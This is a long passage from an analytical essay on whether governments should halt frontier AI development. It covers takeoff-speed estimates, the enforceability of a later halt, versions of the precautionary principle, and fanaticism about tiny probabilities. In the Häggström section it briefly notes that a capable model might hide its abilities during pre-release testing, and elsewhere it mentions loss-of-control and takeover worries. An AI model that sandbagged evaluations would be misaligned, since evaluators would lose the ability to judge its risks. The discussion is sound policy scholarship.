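By the same figures, the pace of progress would double in nine or ten months and reach ten times today's pace roughly seven months later. A government that waited for the doubling before acting would have about those seven months to negotiate and enforce a halt. That seems very short for an international agreement, though it might be enough if governments had already drafted the terms and tracked the chips.

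This calculation leaves out several things that could slow takeoff. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and it is unclear whether they would need proportionally more as models grow. Large training runs can take three months or more, and useful data may run short. The estimates of r also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from hardware. If so, r would be lower in a takeoff driven by software alone.

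Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired no more people and bought no more chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
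2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They estimate that the first number is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 if capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

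Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and his co-authors think the staff are very probably overestimating. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

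These averages probably hide an upward trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, growth would have been about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors accept that the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The Chan paper also says that AI has not reached the threshold and is probably approaching it, but it cites an earlier version of the Cunningham paper for this, so the two are not independent evidence.

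An acceleration could also start and then stall, which Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, the total would fall only by half. They also think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate at tasks with quick and clear tests of success, such as programming and mathematics, than at everything at once. That would give people time to notice the change, unless skill at AI research or hacking were already enough to be dangerous.

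Even if takeoff lasts more than a year, the warning might come too late. The main scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lasts 18 months from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. The risk of catastrophe starts at about 0.5% a month and reaches about 5% a month just after month 13. Three quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months. If people waited to halt until the risk was obvious, they would have a few months at most. The scenario takes its overall risk and length from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but assumes how the risk is spread over time. It therefore illustrates a takeoff in which most of the risk comes late, without estimating how likely that is.

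The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have also moved a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next one, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Most of these forecasts are about when takeoff will begin, not how fast it will be. But if specialists revise the starting date by years within a single year, it is hard to believe that anyone can predict the speed with confidence.

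The evidence seems compatible with values of w above or below 0.45, so a reader who accepts the numbers in the example could reasonably choose either plan. AI progress does not yet appear to be sustaining its own acceleration, and several bottlenecks could keep takeoff slow. But the feedback is strengthening, and governments may need more time than even a fairly slow takeoff would give them.

Companies could narrow this range by publishing data they already hold. Cunningham and his co-authors ask for figures on how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems, and on how many technical advances come from AI. Chan and his co-authors want governments to consider making companies report such information. Reporting it would help people notice an acceleration early, and would require neither a halt nor more capable models.

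### Would governments still be able to halt later?

The condition assumes that the late halt is equally achievable whenever the warning comes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their first answer to "Why not wait and pause later?" is that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. They therefore propose a cautious limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for any training run, far fewer than GPT-4's training used.

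They also argue that a halt becomes harder to enforce the longer people wait. If someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. More chips will exist in more places, and states may have built secret facilities. The computing power needed to reach a given capability level also falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve.

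This last trend could greatly lower the chip limit that a halt would need. The draft treaty would ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, a standard AI processor, outside monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. After three more years of progress at the usual rate, the same protection would require a limit 27 times lower, which is less than one chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

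The case for halting now is stronger if waiting makes a late halt less effective. If the late halt in the example cuts the risk by 0.08 instead of 0.12, L falls to 0.07, and halting now is better whenever w is above about 0.14. Supporters of a halt may do better to rely on this argument than on takeoff speed, because it applies even if takeoff is slow.

An opponent could reply that an early halt uses up the public's willingness to stop. If governments halted AI in 2027 and nothing bad happened, voters who remembered the economic cost might conclude that the danger was imaginary and refuse to halt again when there was a real warning. On this view, governments should save the halt for when it would do the most good.

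The strength of this reply depends on how far an early halt would damage a later one. Let c be the fraction of the late halt's value that an early halt destroys, whether by exhausting political support or by leaving less for the late halt to do. Halting now is better when

E > c(1 − w)L

If c is 1, governments get only one useful halt, and the original condition applies. If c is 0, they can halt now and again after a warning, so halting now is better whenever E is positive, whatever w is. With the original numbers and a w of only 0.2, an early halt would be worthwhile unless it destroyed more than about two thirds of the value of a later one.

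There is no direct evidence about c, because governments have never imposed a worldwide halt on AI and then lifted it. The value of c could even be negative, because an early agreement would give governments practice in tracking chips and inspecting data centres, which a later halt would require. Scher and his co-authors suggest approaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. These early stages would affect voters little, so they seem unlikely to reduce willingness to stop by much, and they would make a late halt easier to enforce if a warning came.

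## What does a precautionary principle add to expected value?

Every calculation so far has needed a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has one that a sceptic would have to accept. Some supporters of a halt therefore rely on a precautionary principle, which lets people act against a grave threat before they can measure it.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

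Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI closely enough to provide such a record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI therefore depend on judgement, and in a 2022 forecasting tournament the high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from expert forecasters.

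Past accuracy does not show whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is identical except that they never give a figure below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates very rare risks. Yet on a standard measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second was worse.

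Some people suspect published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. But this argument seems weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

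The same reasoning undermines confident claims that AI is safe. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million also has no past cases to count and no reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor give no such figure, but they say that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. A reader replied that people who distrust such forecasts can't be confident about this one either. The reply seems right, although Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

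Their opposition to a halt rests more on a view about the burden of proof. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, only those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. A supporter of a halt could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject this rule.

Another reader pointed out that a single estimate of the probability of doom does not show how much a policy would change the risk, which is the p − q in the inequality. With asteroids, forecasters can estimate the risk if nobody does anything, and then how much a defence would reduce it. With AI there is no obvious such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

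### Three versions of the principle

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Supporters often point to asbestos, because by the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

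The Rio wording requires little. Turner and Hartzell note in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that someone who takes no precautions at all complies with it, provided they don't give scientific uncertainty as their excuse. But Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), thinks that even this modest version matters, because he reads it as excluding any decision-making method that uncertainty would paralyse. A government that refused to regulate AI until someone produced a reliable probability would be using such a method. The Rio wording therefore removes one common argument against a halt, but it does not require a halt. It also allows only cost-effective measures, and opponents deny that a halt is cost-effective.

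Scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists proposed a stronger version at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They said people should take precautions even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established, and that whoever proposes a risky activity should have to prove it safe. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends shifting the burden of proof this way, partly because it requires firms to research the risks they create. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement takes the same form, since it demands scientific consensus before development.

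Probably no developer could provide such proof today. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, lists three problems with the tests companies run before releasing a model. No finite number of tests can cover every situation the model will meet. A capable model might hide its abilities during testing. And the testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe to use. If he is right, putting the burden of proof on developers would in practice stop them from building more capable systems. Supporters of a halt would welcome this, but Narayanan and Kapoor would object that it restricts people's freedom without adequate evidence.

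The third version is a decision rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it often gives poor advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

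1. People do not know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

### Does a halt meet Gardiner's conditions?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is good evidence that the condition about unknown probabilities holds, but a supporter who relies on it can't cite survey results as reliable. It also isn't clear how much ignorance the condition requires. Someone who can say only that the risk lies between 1% and 50% still knows a little about it.

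The condition about realistic outcomes is harder to judge. LeCun thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown, while others point to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident makes loss of control a credible worry, though breaking into one company is far short of permanently taking control from humanity.

Continuing AI development clearly has a possible outcome that nearly everyone would find unacceptable. But the condition about unacceptable outcomes makes sense only if the recommended option is better in this respect. Steel reads Gardiner as requiring the precaution to guarantee that people avoid catastrophe. A halt can't guarantee that, because some country might secretly continue or a nuclear war might happen in the meantime.

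The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. Amodei puts medical progress first among those gains, and someone with a fatal disease would not consider it minor. Supporters can answer that a halt only postpones the gains, or, like Aguirre, that weaker systems can provide nearly all the benefits people want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Extinction is a natural candidate, but people who accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits may doubt that any outcome is so bad that no gain could justify even a tiny chance of it.

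This condition is also awkward for people who accept Bostrom's argument about the size of the future. The minimum a halt offers is a world without superintelligence, which may never get beyond Earth. Someone who thinks the good future is worth billions of times as much as that world cannot also say that they care little about gains above the minimum. Maximin therefore fits best with supporters who mainly want people alive today and their children to survive, and who would be content if humanity never settled other galaxies.

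Maximin could also make the halt permanent, which many supporters would not want. Whenever governments considered lifting it, the rule would favour another extension as long as catastrophe remained a realistic outcome of building superintelligence. With a better estimate of the risk, the rule might no longer apply, since it covers only cases where probabilities are unknown.

Some philosophers doubt that Gardiner's principle adds anything even when all four conditions hold. Greg Bognar argues that people who know nothing about the probabilities would reach the same decisions by treating every outcome as equally likely and maximising expected value. One objection is that this method treats real ignorance like a fair lottery. Steel has a similar worry that the principle is trivial, because the conditions make the decision so easy that several different rules agree on it, which gives little guidance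 on harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether the principle even captures ordinary ideas of caution, and argues that the varied practices of navigators do so better.

### What if a halt is dangerous too?

Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the most influential objection to the strong version. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", not that it leads to bad policies. Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. If people must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, they must avoid both regulating and not regulating.

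Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and miss others. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and often overlook the side effects of regulation. This seems relevant to AI, because if people died of a disease that better AI might have cured, their deaths would be blamed on the disease and would be easy to overlook as a result of halting AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, applied the principle to AI and concluded that it probably gives little help, since nobody can say whether the harms of AI or the loss of its benefits would be worse.

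Turner and Hartzell summarise Neil Manson's objection to a version of the precautionary principle that they call the "catastrophe principle". This principle holds that the bare possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough reason to take precautions. Manson compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because not believing might bring eternal suffering. A familiar reply is that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, it is always possible that a precaution will cause a catastrophe. A halt might, for example, leave the world without the AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

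The next table shows why ignoring probabilities is a problem when both options are dangerous. A good future is worth 100, or 99 if it arrives after a halt, and a catastrophe is worth 0.

| | Only continuing would end in catastrophe | Only halting would end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 99 | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 |

The worst outcome in each row is 0, so maximin cannot choose between them. Under minimax regret, which also needs no probabilities, people compare each option with the best available result in each column and choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. A halt could leave them 100 worse off than continuing, and continuing could leave them 99 worse off than a halt. The rule therefore favours continuing, but only because a halt involves a small delay, which seems a poor reason to choose either option. The choice should depend on which column is more likely, and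 a halt has the higher expected value if the chance of the left column is more than about 50.3%.

Defenders of the principle answer that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that Sunstein assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe threats. Steel looked at supposed examples of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild, easily reversed rules such as warning labels on products containing saccharin. He argues that political systems tend to act too late when an influential group makes money now and the harm is uncertain or far away.

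AI fits that pattern well, since some of the world's richest companies profit from continuing. But a worldwide halt to frontier training would require inspections in every country with large data centres, so we can infer little about its harms from evidence that mild precautions, such as warning labels, rarely do much harm.

### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel accepts that Sunstein's objection needs a better answer, and he rejects some popular ones. One is to apply the principle only when the evidence of harm passes a fixed threshold. This doesn't work if the evidence that the precaution is harmful passes the same threshold. Another is that people have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to do good, so they should refrain from risky activities. But a government that imposes a regulation is acting, not refraining, so this argument gives more support to a company that decides not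 to train a dangerous model than to a government that forces others to stop.

His own answer is that a precaution must match the plausibility and severity of the threat, which he turns into two requirements. The first, consistency, is that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. The second, efficiency, is that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the first.

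Under one of Steel's sample versions of the principle, people should ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. This version would ban frontier training, but it can't justify a halt, because a halt might lead to a war or a permanent dictatorship and so would be banned too. Under another version, if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, people should replace it with an alternative where feasible. This version could justify a halt if there is such evidence about frontier AI but not about the halt.

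Supporters therefore have to find a standard of evidence that the dangers of AI meet and the dangers of a halt do not. The standard can't be too high. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a precautionary principle requires, the less it applies to the uncertain threats it was meant for. If supporters demand strong evidence that superintelligence would cause extinction, the principle may no longer cover AI.

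Steel's consistency requirement still seems the best reply to Sunstein, because it gives people something definite to argue about. They can disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 1%, as long as they agree that the evidence for one danger is clearly stronger than the evidence for the other. But many disputes about a halt are about exactly this. The efficiency requirement also favours a licensing system or a slower pace of development over a halt, if either would pass the consistency requirement with fewer drawbacks.

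### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

A decision rule can be more cautious than expected value and still use probabilities. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, while still giving good ones some weight. In her example, a law student has a 99% chance of a successful career worth 1, and a music student has a 10% chance of one worth 10. Music has a slightly higher expected value (1 against 0.99). A cautious person might square the chance of success before multiplying it by the career's value, which makes law worth about 0.98 and music worth 0.1.

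If we apply the same method to a halt, the good future has a chance of 1 − p without a halt and 1 − q after one. Squaring these chances changes the condition for a halt to

(p − q)(2 − p − q)V > D

Suppose a halt cuts the risk from 5% to 4%. The expected gain is 1% of V, but the cautious person counts it as 1.91%, so they would accept nearly twice as much delay. If a halt cuts the risk from 90% to 80%, the expected gain is 10% of V, but the cautious person counts it as only 3%, because they don't put much value on a one-in-five chance of success. This kind of caution strengthens the case for a halt only when p and q, the risks without and with the halt, add up to less than 1. It would therefore strengthen the argument of someone with moderate fears and weaken that of someone who thinks doom is nearly certain.

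Buchak also argues that people choosing for others whose attitude to risk they don't know should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She is writing about climate policy and future generations, but the argument seems to apply to AI companies, whose decisions affect billions of people they have never consulted. It applies equally to governments considering a halt. Any chance that the halt itself causes a catastrophe is included in q and gets the same extra weight.

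In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that a dislike of risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If she is right, the reason for precaution is how bad the worst outcomes are, and ignorance of the odds matters less. Her method still needs probabilities, so it does not solve the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised.

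### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

What precaution requires also depends on how a catastrophe would happen. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what might prevent it. They describe four possibilities: technical obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people ban it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or safety measures work almost perfectly. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh responds that they consider only one kind of risk.

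Vredenburgh takes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh a distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden large event, such as a nuclear war, which people or AIs with central control could start deliberately. An accumulative risk builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military, and makes these systems more fragile until a shock causes them to fail together. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which happens because banks have slowly become more vulnerable and dependent on one another, without any one bank planning it.

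A ban on more capable systems could prevent a sudden catastrophe, but it would do much less about a gradual one, because the gradual danger comes from how widely people use AI as well as how capable it is. Vredenburgh says that even a technical limit on AI's abilities would not remove this danger. The same seems true of a halt to frontier training, since people could keep putting existing models into power grids, banks and armies. For gradual risks, she suggests monitoring how well whole systems would withstand a shock, much as central banks have tested commercial banks since the 2008 crisis.

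Gradual risks are also harder to notice in time. Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees for sudden risks, but she points out that a fragile system may absorb small failures until it reaches a tipping point. Before 2008, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. This is a reason to expect fewer useful warnings than someone waiting for an accident might hope for.

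Vredenburgh also finds a problem with applying the precautionary principle to AI at all. A single new model may add very little risk and bring large benefits, so the principle may favour releasing it. The same is true of each later model. But the total risk from all these releases may be high enough for the principle to recommend stopping. The principle doesn't settle whether to judge one model or the whole series, and a government that judges one at a time may never find a point at which to stop. She expects politicians to take the short view, as they have with climate change.

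That leaves the plan of releasing AI and hoping for an accident serious enough to cause a ban but not serious enough to end the world. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak to get such an accident would use the victims as a means to protect others. If regulators refuse to do this, she says, humanity's survival depends largely on luck.

### Risking everyone's lives

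Häggström begins with a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to Sam Altman's decision in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability of catastrophe, more than eight billion lives might have been at stake, and Altman hadn't asked those people for permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver has.

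He recognises that the benefits of AI are much greater too, but the comparison still favours his side because nobody needs to cross the bridge five minutes sooner. A passenger having a heart attack might reasonably accept a 1% risk to reach hospital faster. How close AI comes to that case depends on how many people would die while waiting for its benefits.

Häggström doesn't think people should need to give individual consent to every risky technology. If everyone had a veto, nobody could build anything that affects many people. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. No country has held such an election. The same standard would apply to a halt, since it would also affect people who had not agreed to it.

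He is more cautious about expected value, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average, which seems an appalling toll for one product, but he does not treat this figure as decisive. He also prefers not to rely on the lives of people far in the future, since the deaths of people alive now are reason enough to act.

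Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. His estimate of the present risk is as hard to justify as any other. He makes a stronger argument when he says that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model.

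Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. To keep the total risk to 2%, each of those 35 models could carry only about 0.06%. A government could also avoid Vredenburgh's problem by setting one limit for the whole series and counting each release against it. But it would need estimates of the risk from each model, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can provide.

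## Does the argument rest on tiny chances of enormous stakes?

Häggström was reluctant to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and many critics suspect that the case for a halt rests on little more than that. They accuse its supporters of fanaticism, which means preferring even the tiniest chance of an enormous gain to a near-certain moderate gain.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The gamble saves 10,000 lives on average, so anyone who maximises expected value will choose it, even though it will almost certainly save no one and the 1,000 people will die. An expected-value maximiser would make the same choice if the chance were a million times smaller and the number of lives a million times larger.

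*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells this as a story. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, partly because he finds larger promises harder to believe. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which is an expected gain of about 100 days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

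In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal names a probability before he hears the offer, and the mugger then picks a prize large enough to outweigh it. If Pascal's doubts grew as fast as the promises, no offer would persuade him. This reply is harder to make against the claim that humanity could have a vast future, because astronomy gives some support for the large numbers.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells Pascal's mugging with humanity's long-term future at stake. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a deadly plague, and that buying one more pint will keep a vaccine factory running. The descendant thinks the plague has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the claim about the pint a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, so buying the pint saves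 ten lives on average. The stranger then points out that every action has some tiny effect on the risk of extinction, even the choice of which shop to drive to. Someone who took this seriously would have to consider extinction before every action.

### Why avoiding fanaticism is difficult

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is harder to reject than it seems. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance by a tenth of a per cent, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but the chance that it works is less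 than one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

Anyone who ranks these tickets has to accept one of three things:

1. Recklessness: for any certain gain, however good, a large enough prize is better even if the chance of getting it is arbitrarily small.
2. Timidity: at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
3. Inconsistency: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

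Beckstead and Thomas find that timidity has strange results, though it might seem the most sensible of these. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version would save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases in which the old one worked, and 999 in the other 1% of those cases. This seems much better. Another change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998, which also seems better. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original, even though every change looked like an improvement.

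People usually explain timidity by saying that value has an upper limit. But then the importance of what we do here depends on how much good has happened elsewhere, since a universe near the limit has little room to improve. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping people in extreme poverty could be trivial because things went well long ago in distant galaxies. Buchak's rule, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, does not avoid recklessness either, because a large enough prize can still make up for the reduced weight on winning it.

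Wilkinson accepts the reckless option in *In defence of fanaticism*. He starts with a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life and spending it on research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He agrees that choosing the research is counterintuitive but thinks people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million.

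Wilkinson's case for fanaticism does not depend on expected value. One of his arguments resembles the devil's offers, and he admits that a critic could reject it by denying that a large enough prize always makes up for a slightly smaller chance. Another uses the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every prize is multiplied by the same positive number. Someone who would take a gamble at small stakes but refuse a scaled-up version at enormous stakes violates this principle. That person isn't obviously unreasonable, and a critic of fanaticism could reply that scale matters.

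Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, but people live once and will probably never see the rare win. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so a policy of taking such gambles may work out well across all of them. This reply works poorly when the gamble is with humanity's survival, because nobody can repeat it after losing.

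Monton's proposal needs a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, and the mathematician Condorcet one in 144,768. But any danger can fall below a threshold if someone describes it narrowly enough. The chance that AI will cause extinction on a particular Tuesday is tiny, whatever the chance that it will do so this century. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring the most extreme good and bad outcomes instead, though they think this has problems too. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise rules for ignoring small probabilities lead either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

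Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that the evidence is often too coarse to separate them from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about forecasts of extinction. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas that people can set formal decision theory aside when huge values lead to paradox. That seems reasonable, but it does not tell us which cases to set aside.

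### Is the chance of catastrophe tiny?

Most supporters of a halt do not have to settle this dispute, because they think the chance of catastrophe is 5%, 20% or higher. A 5% chance is 500 times Buffon's threshold. Even if 5% were a hundredfold exaggeration, the true chance would be one in 2,000, still five times the threshold. People take far smaller risks seriously without anyone calling them fanatics. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that a cyclist has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile ride. Wearing a helmet still seems sensible.

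Some advocates do argue from small chances of enormous stakes, which critics object to. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who said that even a small probability of existential risk matters greatly once multiplied by everyone it would affect. In the same article, the philosopher Patrick Lin worried that even if the chance of a catastrophe were 0.000001%, the enormous stakes would "break the formula every time".

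The reply that 5% is not tiny is also weaker than it seems, because p − q, the amount by which a halt reduces the risk, can be tiny even when p is not. Nate Soares similarly told Conn that the attention people give a risk should depend on how useful that attention would be.

### Where small probabilities come back

How much an action reduces the risk depends on who takes it. The next table is based on the assumption that a successful worldwide halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. It gives illustrative chances that each actor would determine whether the halt succeeds.

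| Who acts | Chance of making the difference | Resulting fall in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that can impose a worldwide halt with an even chance of holding | 1 in 2 | 1 in 40 |
| One country whose ban might lead others to join | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One advocate campaigning for a halt | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million |

Governments acting together would have more than a tiny chance of making a difference, even allowing for a serious chance that the halt fails. One country probably would too, though a sceptic might put its influence much lower. An individual advocate's chance is tiny, and someone who followed Monton's advice would ignore it. But the advocate doesn't need to assume a vast future to justify campaigning, since a one-in-200-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 40 lives on average.

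Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that even people who discount small probabilities should care about extinction. By her estimates, set out in a forum post titled *Summary*, $10,000 spent on bednets saves 2.5 lives, while the same sum spent on AI safety cuts the chance of extinction this century by one in 10 billion. If the population reaches and stays at 11 billion, the safety spending does more good as long as humanity survives another 265 years. The comparison is about safety research, so it is only indirect evidence of what campaigning for a halt might achieve.

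Kosonen also considers the objection that one person's effect is too small to count. If an asteroid were approaching and each of many missiles had only a small chance of stopping it, nobody who ignored small chances would launch one, even though launching them all might be almost certain to save everyone. She therefore suggests that people should consider what they can achieve together. She estimates that $1 billion of AI safety spending would cut extinction risk by at least one in 100,000. This deliberately conservative figure is below Buffon's threshold and only just above Condorcet's.

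A commenter on the forum post objected that utilitarians have no obvious reason to care about a collective probability, since each person can choose only their own actions. This is a serious problem for an individual deciding whether to donate, but it matters less for deciding whether a halt is good policy. Similarly, one ballot almost never decides an election, but this has no bearing on which party should govern.

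### Does the argument need a vast future?

Small probabilities also enter through V, the value of a good future. Suppose the good future will almost certainly last 1,000 years, but has a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting a billion, and that every year is worth the same. Its expected length is then about 101,000 years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. A halt that cuts the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to about 1,010 years, compared with 10 years if we ignored the unlikely case. The small probability makes the loss from delay look negligible, though it is unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

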